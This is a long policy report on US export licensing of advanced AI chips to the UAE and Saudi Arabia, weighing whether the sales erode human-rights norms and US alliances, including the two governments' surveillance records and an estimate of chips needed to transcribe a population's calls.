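# Do US sales of AI chips to Gulf partners undermine the norms and alliances they are meant to protect?

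## How the United States controls who buys advanced AI chips

Since May 2025 the United States has agreed to let buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia acquire large numbers of advanced AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. Both countries cooperate closely with Washington on security, and both have poor human-rights records. The sales are part of a wider policy of chip diffusion, which lets many countries buy advanced American AI chips so that they build on American technology. Critics argue that the Gulf sales weaken international norms on AI and strain the alliances Washington relies on. Defenders answer that the sales keep China out and give Washington leverage over the buyers. The strength of both arguments depends on what Washington has permitted, for whom and on what terms. It has licensed far fewer chips than the announced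 deals cover, and fewer still have been delivered.

### Chips and data centres

An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running a model. A single chip is of little use to a leading developer, so companies link tens or hundreds of thousands of them in a data centre, which has the electricity, cooling and networking to run them together. Frontier compute means the type and amount of computing power that the most capable AI models need.

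The industry measures these sites by the power they draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a site needs roughly 500,000 chips to use that much. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, estimates a cost of $37.9 billion for a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi with the computing power of about two million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. The two chip counts are consistent if each newer chip does the work of about four H100s.

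Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that leading AI developers buy. AMD sells a rival line, and Google and Amazon design their own. Almost all of these companies depend on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, for their best chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only a few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can build. A newcomer would need years and tens of billions of dollars to reproduce this supply chain. Because the chain uses American designs, software and tools throughout, the US government claims authority over advanced chips even when a factory in Taiwan ships them straight to Abu Dhabi.

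### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission, often with conditions, to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. The United States issues these licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, as the House Republican Policy Committee explains, covers "dual-use" items with both commercial and potential military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations.

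An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS gives controlled items classification numbers, such as 3A090 for the most powerful AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 consists mostly of close US allies in Europe and Asia. The D groups list countries that concern BIS for a specific reason, such as chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) or a US arms embargo (D:5, which includes China). A country can belong to more than one group.

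When an item and its destination together trigger a licence requirement, the exporter must apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. BIS may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as guarded premises or regular reports. A licence exception lets any exporter that meets its published terms ship without applying. The exception that matters most for the Gulf is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers a wide range of sensitive goods. STA still requires the parties to certify, notify and keep records, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a guide for exporters by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

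BIS attached its safeguards for Gulf chip sales to the individual licences, so a shipment that needs no licence carries none of those conditions. It is subject only to the general prohibitions, such as the bans on certain military end uses and on dealing with blacklisted buyers.

### Allies and partners

Officials in Washington and the Gulf use the word "ally" loosely. In this report, an established ally is a state with a long-standing mutual-defence treaty with the United States, and a partner is a state that cooperates with Washington on security without one. Brookings' *Who are America's allies and are they paying their fair share* dates the core treaties to the early Cold War: NATO in 1949, Japan and the pact with Australia and New Zealand in 1951, and South Korea in 1953. The Lieber Institute at West Point notes that the Philippines also signed one in 1951 and that the Pacific treaties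 all remain in force.

In September 2024 the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India then shared. The designation supports joint training and exercises. It differs from the older category of Major Non-NATO Ally, and Morgan Lewis notes that it does not by itself authorise any exports. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2026), was making a political claim rather than a legal one when he described his country as "one of the most steadfast US allies" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*.

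Saudi Arabia is still a partner rather than a treaty ally, despite its title of Major Non-NATO Ally. President Trump announced on 18 November 2025 that he was granting the title. The law requires written notice to Congress at least 30 days before such a designation (DLA Piper, 2025), and the White House made it formal on 13 January 2026 in its *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026). The status eases some rules on arms sales, but it does not include the mutual-defence guarantee that NATO members have (The Express Tribune, 2025), and it does not change how AI chips are licensed.

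### From the 2023 licence requirement to the Diffusion Rule

At first, US chip controls mainly targeted China. In October 2023, BIS extended them to countries in several of the D groups, out of concern that Chinese companies would obtain chips through third countries that they could no longer buy directly. The extension covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia because both belonged to Group D:4, the missile-technology group, which had nothing to do with AI. From then on, every sale of advanced AI chips to either country needed US government approval.

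In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for sales worldwide, then relaxed that requirement by tier. Buyers in 18 favoured countries and territories, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could purchase almost freely. BIS would by default refuse licences for China, Russia and other states under arms embargo. The other 120 or so countries fell into a middle tier, each with a national ceiling equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its ceiling by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards the ceiling, and vetted companies could obtain allowances beyond it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier. Several NATO members, including Poland, were annoyed to be placed there too.

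The tiers never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May, as Trump began a tour of the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS promised a replacement, but in July 2026 its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one, according to a Morgan Lewis report.

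The worldwide licence requirement remains in the regulations, but BIS has stopped enforcing most of it, so "rescission" slightly overstates what happened. The agency set out its practice in a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It enforces the requirement for destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they also belong to A:5 or A:6, and for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever those companies operate. For the Gulf, this meant that the January 2025 ceilings disappeared but the 2023 licence requirement stayed. In the months after the tour, "the chips did not flow," according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

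### The announcements of May 2025

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5 GW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The campus was to cover ten square miles and begin with 1 GW. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, would build it and operate it with American companies. The two governments reserved the computing power for US "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. At full size the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

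The chip numbers came from unnamed people close to the talks. Two of them told Reuters of a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* reported that a fifth of these, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and the rest to American companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle. A Bloomberg story published in Fortune, *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), gave the same annual figure and said G42's share over the life of the deal would be equivalent to 1 to 1.5 million H100s. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, called the arrangement "a guaranteed import quota" in *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, but the two news reports do not support this, since both described a draft.

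The draft would have let the UAE import ten times as many chips in one year as the Diffusion Rule's basic ceiling allowed over three years, and the chips could have been more powerful. However, the old rule would also have let vetted American companies bring in chips beyond that ceiling.

Saudi Arabia's promises came through Humain, an AI company that the kingdom founded the same month under its sovereign wealth fund. NVIDIA announced that Humain would install several hundred thousand of its chips over five years, in data centres of up to 500 MW, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips from its Blackwell generation. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reported that by November the plan had grown to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, with some now planned for sites in the United States. These were statements of commercial intent, and the companies still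 had to obtain licences.

### The licences of 2025

The first licences under the UAE agreement came in October 2025 and covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that BIS issued them after the UAE had committed to invest a matching amount in the United States.

The U.S. Department of Commerce did not approve sales to G42 and Humain until 19 November, when it announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that both companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The figure applies to each company separately. Pietsch (2025) reported 35,000 each in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, and the House Republican Policy Committee counts 70,000 in total.

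The 35,000 chips are few compared with the announced totals. They amount to about a third of what the draft deal would have given G42 every year, and about 6% of Humain's 600,000. They would fill a data centre of about 70 MW by the Middle East Institute's ratio, or 100 MW according to Just Security. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. The Middle East Institute, which favours the sales, urged it to publish them and to set a timetable for delivery after approval, because chips lose much of their value during the delay.

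### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, citing the country's support in the war with Iran, its trade and investment ties with the United States, and its own system of export controls. The rule does not let everyone in the UAE buy AI chips as freely as a buyer in Germany can, a limit that many accounts omit.

Moving the UAE to Country Group A:5 would on its own have freed it from the chip licence requirement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not enforce that requirement against A:5 countries. BIS therefore made an exception for the UAE. Advanced chips going there still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are listed in the new Supplement No. 8 as approved to receive them. BIS also kept a licence requirement for a lower-performance class of AI chips, with the same exemption. A:5 status normally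 makes the licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) available to a whole country, but in the UAE only listed bodies may use it.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA for other sensitive goods | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | No licence | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, and agencies' contractors and grantees |
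| G42 (with G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No licence | No | Expires 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Licence | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Everyone else | Licence | No | May apply to join the list |

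A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

The approval for G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. In the rule's preamble, BIS says the two firms must apply again to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. The condition is also missing from the operative text. Read literally, that text would end the approval on the expiry date even if G42 had become a US company, unless BIS issued a further notice.

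Only two Emirati companies can buy the chips without a licence, both for less than nine months, and the rule expressly denies that freedom to state-owned corporations as a class. Just Security's analysis, which is critical of the policy, overstates the rule's reach. It describes the Commerce Department as having lifted restrictions on chip exports "to the UAE" and refers to "state-backed Emirati companies like G42" that can now buy chips by the million. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, correctly reported on the day of the change that licence-free access was for the government and approved companies.

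The critics read the rule correctly on other points. It sets no limit on quantity, so until April G42 may import as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. The armed forces are on the list with no end date. The security conditions in earlier licences do not apply to new licence-free shipments, though BIS stresses that its restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still do. Beyond AI, the rule makes the Emirati government eligible to receive certain military items and satellite equipment under STA, and it ends special restrictions on American support for the country's missile and drone programmes. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year.

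### What has arrived

Deliveries are the hardest part to confirm. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of chips, of unstated size, had reached G42 before the July rule. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly running on them.

The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's status, so Humain still needs a licence for its chips. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to seek the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis thinks the UAE rule will be the template for other partners. Humain's more recent plans are smaller than its early ones. In October 2026 it expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 MW of computing capacity, of which 50 MW is for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

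The most visible test in the UAE is Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus, which G42 is building for OpenAI's use. As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI listed the site's working capacity as zero and projected 200 MW for December 2026 and the full gigawatt for January 2028. However, Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old and predated the war. Firmer news came in December, when G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 MW, or 4% of the planned campus (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Khazna was beginning to commission the buildings, which has to happen before any computing can start there.

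The other 96% is less certain than it looked in May 2025. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target, with a map that placed it beside an air base where American aircraft are stationed. Just Security estimates that a six-month construction delay, somewhat higher building costs and war insurance would together make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. In September Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that planners were redrawing the single campus as a network of smaller, fortified sites, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data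 centre*). In its December announcement, Khazna mentioned preparations for a next phase of the project, which would be consistent with either design.

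## The argument that the sales defeat their own purpose

The Gulf sales defeat their own purpose if they damage what American officials want them to secure, and officials have named several aims.

### What Washington wants from diffusion

The administration set out its policy in two documents on 23 July 2025, two months after the Gulf announcements. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposes exporting the whole American technology "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It calls failing to meet this demand "an unforced error", because those countries would turn to America's rivals. In an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump told the Commerce Department to collect proposed export packages from groups of companies and offered the chosen packages federal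 loans and guarantees. The order's stated purpose is to have the world adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models", both to "strengthen relationships with our allies" and to secure technological dominance. Applicants must describe their hardware, models and cybersecurity and comply with export controls, but the listed requirements do not include human rights.

In speeches and interviews, officials talk mostly about market share. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said he wanted "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in January 2026 that if the entire world is using Chinese technology in five years, one can assume that China won the race (The National (2026)).

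The sales are also meant to attract Gulf investment. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, Sacks said he wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI" rather than for Chinese infrastructure. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, he has described a provision requiring the UAE to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

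The argument is serious because the administration says it wants closer alliances and influence over how the world governs AI, as well as market share and investment. If it wanted only market share and investment, harm to norms or alliances would be a drawback of the policy but would not defeat its purpose.

The official aim on alliances is plain, but the aim on norms, the shared expectations about how states ought to behave, is narrower than many critics assume. In the Action Plan, the White House favours international rules that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and objects to Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In the same passage it accuses the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, among others, of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. The British think tank Chatham House summed up its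 reading of the plan in a title, *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). Showing that the sales weaken a code written at the OECD would therefore not show that they defeat this administration's purpose, though showing that they help to normalise authoritarian surveillance would come much closer.

### Feakin's warning

Tobias Feakin, a technology specialist at the British defence think tank RUSI, made this argument in the week after Trump's Gulf tour. In RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*, he warned that Gulf governments could use the new technology for surveillance, repression or military purposes. He wrote that its spread "may ultimately undermine the very norms and alliances the US seeks to uphold".

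Feakin worries about norms because, he argues, access to American technology now depends on "strategic loyalty, and, often, the ability to pay" rather than on shared values or compatible regulation. Owners of advanced chips can use them to speed up surveillance, military AI and influence operations, and he sees no international guardrails to stop them. He also worries about alliances. The Biden administration had pressed European and Indo-Pacific allies to join its semiconductor controls, and he writes that those allies "may bristle at what looks like a double standard" when Gulf partners receive the best chips "with minimal conditions".

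The essay is a short commentary, and its main claims are forecasts. Feakin cites no ally that had complained and no case of repression carried out with American chips. He also treats the import of 500,000 chips a year as an agreed deal when it was still a draft. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* pointed out in 2025 that the conditions were unknown. Later events partly support his argument, because the security conditions of the November 2025 licences do not apply to licence-free sales under the July 2026 rule.

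### The five premises

Feakin does not set out his reasoning step by step. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The buyers are likely to use the computing power for repression or war.
2. Norms against such uses exist, and their force depends partly on American conduct.
3. Selling the chips without human-rights conditions weakens those norms.
4. Established allies see a double standard and cooperate less with Washington.
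5. These losses are greater than what the United States gains from the sales.

Premises 1 to 3 form one branch of the argument, about norms, and premise 4 forms another, about alliances. Either branch can hold if the other fails.

The norms part of the argument is strongest when all three of its premises hold. If a Gulf government uses the chips to track dissidents but no norm against doing so has any force, the dissidents' suffering is a reason not to sell, but the sale has not eroded a norm. If the buyers never misuse a chip, the sale could still do some damage, because other governments might conclude that Washington no longer holds a poor human-rights record against a buyer.

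Premise 1 mainly concerns the chips that Gulf governments and their companies control. Sacks said that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute" under the UAE deal, according to CEPA. The premise matters more since the July 2026 rule, which put the Emirati armed forces and other government agencies on the approved list. These agencies also became eligible to receive, without a licence, goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, including police equipment, according to the Federal Register notice.

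The claim that the sales harm alliances does not depend on how the Gulf states use the chips. Even if the UAE used them only to run hospitals, Poland and Estonia, NATO members that the Biden administration had put in its middle tier, could still resent the terms now enjoyed by a country with no treaty obligations to the United States. Allied governments also might not mind the sales, perhaps because they hope for Gulf investment themselves, and the norms could still weaken.

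Premise 4 claims that allies see a double standard and that they cooperate less as a result, but the first can be true without the second. *Trump brings AI, not democracy, to the Middle East* (2025), a commentary in the Australian publication The Strategist, contrasted the Gulf deals with Washington's treatment of small Pacific states, which it had offered undersea cables on condition that they reject Chinese networks. The commentary advised Australia to make sure that its own deals with Washington served its security as well as its economy, but did not recommend cooperating less.

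Losing allies' cooperation would seriously weaken American export controls, which depend heavily on the Netherlands and Japan because of their chipmaking machinery. In the Action Plan, the White House asks allies to adopt these controls and not to "backfill", meaning to sell what American firms may not. The plan also provides for pressure on countries that refuse, through tariffs and a rule that extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. An ally might therefore comply while trusting Washington less, and the damage would be hard to see from outside.

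### Why diversion to China is a separate worry

Much of the dispute over the Gulf sales concerns diversion, the risk that the chips, or remote access to them, will reach China. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) distinguishes this from the risk that authoritarian governments will use the chips for malign purposes themselves. If the UAE used a data centre in Abu Dhabi to monitor critics, premise 1 would be true even if every chip stayed on site and no Chinese customer could log in.

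The administration's public assurances mostly address diversion. In May 2025 a National Security Council spokesman promised to keep the most advanced technology out of the hands of "our adversaries" (Axios, *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "strong security guarantees" against diversion (The Hill, *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race*). Officials came closest to premise 1 in July 2026, when they praised the UAE's commitment to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of sensitive technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). The document does not define "misuse".

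Sacks called the fear of diversion "bogus" in March 2026, arguing that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). This is weak evidence. The attacks show that Iran regarded the UAE as being on the American side in the war, but not who was renting its computers. Kratsios made a better point, that racks of AI chips weigh tonnes and are hard to smuggle. Even so, a week before Sacks spoke, US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert American AI chips to China. A Chinese company can also rent computing power over the internet without moving any chips.

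Just Security warned that the July 2026 rule removed limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE, because those limits had been conditions of the export licences. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the administration issued new rules in November against such access through overseas data centres. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that members of Congress pressed for further chip-control laws the same month, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

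Even if these measures kept Chinese users from getting any of the chips, they would not affect the first four premises. Diversion directly affects only premise 5, because chips that reach China reduce what Washington gains from selling to the Gulf.

### Selling compared with refusing

Establishing premise 5 requires comparing the harm that follows a sale with the harm that would have occurred without it, because the sale is responsible only for the difference. If a security agency could carry out the same surveillance with older or Chinese equipment, refusing to sell would prevent none of it. The remaining harm would be the damage that American participation does to norms. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether China could supply the chips instead.

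Refusing to sell chips can also reduce goodwill toward Washington. Sacks defended the sales in July 2025 by noting that the United States already had hostile relations with Iran, on one side of the Persian Gulf, and asking, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (The National (2025)). The Center for a New American Security wrote that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule "sparked backlash from allies and partners" (CNAS (2025)). The sales and the Diffusion Rule may therefore both have annoyed allies, so evidence that the sales did does not prove that refusing them would have annoyed allies less.

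The result also depends on which alternative the sales are compared with. Selling without rights conditions could be better than refusing to sell but worse than selling with such conditions. The main participants in the debate disagree about which of these options to choose.

One option is to restrict the sales. The AI developer Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule and has called for keeping chips in democratic countries, according to Just Security. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because its rival OpenAI is due to use the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. Refusing to sell avoids the harm in premise 3, because it does not signal indifference. Supporters of restriction need to show either that the buyers could not easily go elsewhere, or that keeping American companies out of the business is worthwhile even if the buyers could.

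**Sell freely.** Sacks is the best-known advocate of this position. His case rests on the comparison in premise 5. He told Fox Business that rejecting the Gulf states would "drive them into the arms of China" and create "a Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to the Chinese chipmaker and to China's overseas infrastructure programme. "Freely" is relative, since most Gulf buyers still need licences, but none of the conditions the administration has made public concerns human rights.

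**Sell on conditions.** Janet Egan, a researcher at CNAS, argues the reverse of premise 3 in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). She argues that the leading supplier of computing power can set acceptable-use policies, security requirements and monitoring for everyone who depends on it, so a country that stays out of the market gives up its say over the norms. She wants Washington to supply its partners while keeping the most powerful computing clusters in the United States and its closest allies. She supports continued cooperation with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards that stop them overtaking the United States in computing power.

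The safeguards that Egan recommends for the Gulf protect American security but would do little for an Emirati dissident. CSET's brief on the Gulf deals comes closer to recommending rights conditions. It proposes building transparency and accountability into the infrastructure to project democratic values through partners that are not democracies. CSET warns that without such mechanisms and continued American leverage, diffusion could be American-led "in name only".

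Feakin's argument about norms therefore challenges both unrestricted sales and sales with only security conditions. It would have little force against a sale with rights conditions that Washington was able and willing to enforce. CFR reports that in 2024 the US government made G42 give up its Chinese hardware before Microsoft could invest in it. This is a partial precedent because it shows that a Gulf company will accept demanding terms in return for American technology. But those terms were about China, and a government might put up much more resistance to conditions on how it treats its own citizens.

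### What would count as evidence

The table lists findings that would support or weaken each premise.

| Premise | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Likely misuse | Gulf security agencies or armed forces run surveillance or weapons programmes on American chips, or have a record of similar conduct with other technology | Audits find only civilian and commercial work, or the repression in question needs no advanced chips |
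| 2. Norms that depend on American conduct | Governments cite a common rule when they criticise such uses, and apply it more firmly when Washington does | Governments ignored the rule before 2025, or uphold it whatever Washington does |
| 3. Sales weaken the norms | Governments stop criticising or excusing breaches, or cite the Gulf deals as a precedent | Criticism continues as before, and other suppliers keep or add rights conditions |
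| 4. Allies cooperate less | Allied officials cite the Gulf terms when they refuse or delay joint measures | Allies continue to accept costly joint controls, or seek similar deals with the Gulf |
| 5. Losses exceed gains | The Gulf states had no comparable supplier, and Washington won few concessions | Chinese companies could have filled the orders, or buyers changed their conduct to keep the supply |

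Some of this evidence does not exist yet because few chips have arrived in the Gulf. For now, the case for premise 1 has to rely on how the two governments have used other technology.

The main difficulty with premise 3 is separating the effects of the sales from the effects of Washington's other actions. Three months before the Gulf tour, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the administration has since criticised most of the bodies that write international principles on AI. If norms have weakened since 2025, the chip sales are only one possible cause. A government citing the Gulf deals to justify its own exports would be much better evidence than a general decline in norms.

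Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners, including the UAE, Qatar and Israel, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026. The declaration is part of the wider American initiative Pax Silica, which Japan joined in December 2025, after the first Gulf licences. This counts against any claim that the sales have driven allies away. But signing a declaration requires little sacrifice from a government, and a better test of premise 4 is whether allies will give up profitable sales to China at Washington's request.

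The gains in premise 5 are also disputed. Just Security found that the UAE had apparently made no new security commitments in return for its July 2026 upgrade, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed instead to the UAE's support in the war with Iran and its renewed promise to invest in American data centres. But the UAE had given that support before the upgrade and had already promised the investment in May 2025, so neither clearly resulted from the July rule.

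## Whether the chips would make repression easier

Few chips have been delivered, so the claim that Gulf governments would use them for repression or war rests on how those governments already treat their critics and how much more the chips would let them do.

### The two governments' records

Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), part of the American research group's yearly survey of political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 18 points out of 100. Its *Saudi Arabia* report gives the kingdom 9. The group's 2025 survey of internet freedom scores them closer together, at 28 in its *United Arab Emirates* report and 25 in its *Saudi Arabia* report. About half of each internet score reflects how easily people can get online. Both countries score zero out of six on whether people can use the internet without punishment, and zero on whether they are free from state surveillance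 online.

In March 2025 an Emirati court upheld the convictions of 53 human-rights defenders and dissidents, 43 of whom had received life sentences, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026). The charges arose from peaceful activism, particularly an advocacy group formed in 2010, and most of the defendants had been in prison since an earlier mass trial in 2013. The blogger Ahmed Mansoor received 15 years. Two months before the ruling, the government designated 11 dissidents and relatives of dissidents as terrorists without due process. Anyone in the UAE who communicates with them risks life in prison, which gives the authorities a reason to monitor who talks to whom.

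Saudi courts punish online speech just as harshly. Freedom House lists a cartoonist who received 23 years for drawings the authorities considered insulting, and a British national who received ten years for a post he had deleted. In June 2025 the kingdom executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser after a secret trial. But the authorities also released at least 44 prisoners between December 2024 and February 2025, including several jailed for peaceful expression, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Saudi Arabia* (2026). Those released still face travel bans and surveillance.

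Saudi Arabia's prosecutions for speech are better evidence than its executions of how the government might use a tool that searches what people say. The kingdom executed at least 356 people in 2025, a record, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). But that figure is a poor measure of political repression, because well over half of the people executed by October had been convicted of nonviolent drug offences.

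### Surveillance before the chips

Both governments have also spied on critics digitally. The 2022 edition of Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* collects the main Emirati cases. Former American intelligence officers worked on Project Raven, a hacking operation that the Emirati firm DarkMatter managed from 2016 and Reuters exposed in 2019. One of its tools gave operators access to targets' iPhones. Staff also had orders to monitor social media and identify people who had insulted the government. DarkMatter's founder denied that the firm took part in hacking. In September 2021, three of the Americans agreed with US prosecutors to pay $1.7 million for breaking export-control rules.

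The ToTok case involves people close to the main Emirati chip buyer. ToTok was a free calling and messaging app with millions of users. In December 2019 the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that the UAE used it to track users' conversations, movements and contacts (DW, *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE*, 2019). Apple and Google removed the app. The UAE government denied the report (Paganini, *UAE government denies using ToTok for mass surveillance*, 2019), and the app's founders called the allegations "vicious rumors".

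Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025) states that G42 developed ToTok. Freedom House, more cautiously, names the publisher as Breej Holding, an affiliate of DarkMatter, and cites research that traced three connected companies to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who chairs G42. Both accounts link G42's chairman to an app that American officials considered a spying tool.

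Both governments have also used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that can take over a phone without the owner doing anything. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, attributed attacks on 36 Al Jazeera journalists and staff to operators in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

The best-tested Saudi case went through the English courts. In January 2026 the High Court ruled in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Saini, 2026) for a satirist living in London whose two phones had been infected with Pegasus in 2018. It awarded him £3m (Citizen Lab, *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying*, 2026). Saudi Arabia did not take part, so nobody contested the evidence at that hearing. But in 2022, while Saudi Arabia was still disputing the court's jurisdiction, another judge had found that the kingdom probably carried out the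 attack. It did not appeal against that finding.

These operations show an established willingness to spy on critics at home and abroad. They also weaken the case against the chip sales, because none of them required a large number of advanced AI chips.

### What the chips would add

Software that turns speech into text removes the need for people to listen to every call a security service records, because a computer can search the text. If 11 million residents of the UAE each spend 30 minutes a day on the phone, they produce 5.5 million hours of speech a day. Listening to all of it would take almost 700,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

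The number of chips this needs depends on how fast each one transcribes. At 200 hours of speech per hour, a chip running day and night gets through 4,800 hours, so about 1,150 chips could transcribe every call. That is some 3% of the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025. Published speeds vary widely around that assumption:

| Transcription system | Hours of speech per chip per hour | Chips needed | Share of 35,000 |
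|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Omnilingual ASR, 7B | 66 | 3,470 | 9.9% |
| Adapted Gemma 4 encoder, for Gulf Arabic | 139 | 1,650 | 4.7% |
| Assumed rate | 200 | 1,150 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7B | 1,220 | 190 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6B | 2,000 | 115 | 0.3% |

The slowest speed comes from *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of transcription systems. The two fastest come from the Chinese developer's own tests in *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), in which a single unnamed device processed 128 recordings at once. The leaderboard lists the larger Qwen model at only 148. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) cautions that such speeds depend on the hardware, so they are comparable only when measured on the same machine. A service with millions of recordings could also process many at once, which is a reason to use the higher figures.

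Language coverage raises the number of chips needed. The Qwen models handle Arabic, English and Hindi but not Urdu, Bengali or Malayalam, which many migrant workers in the UAE speak. Meta's model covers 1,676 languages but is slower. Covering the whole population would therefore realistically take between a few hundred and about 3,500 chips. The population figure used here is probably high, since Freedom House gives 9.4 million, and the estimate counts each call between two residents twice.

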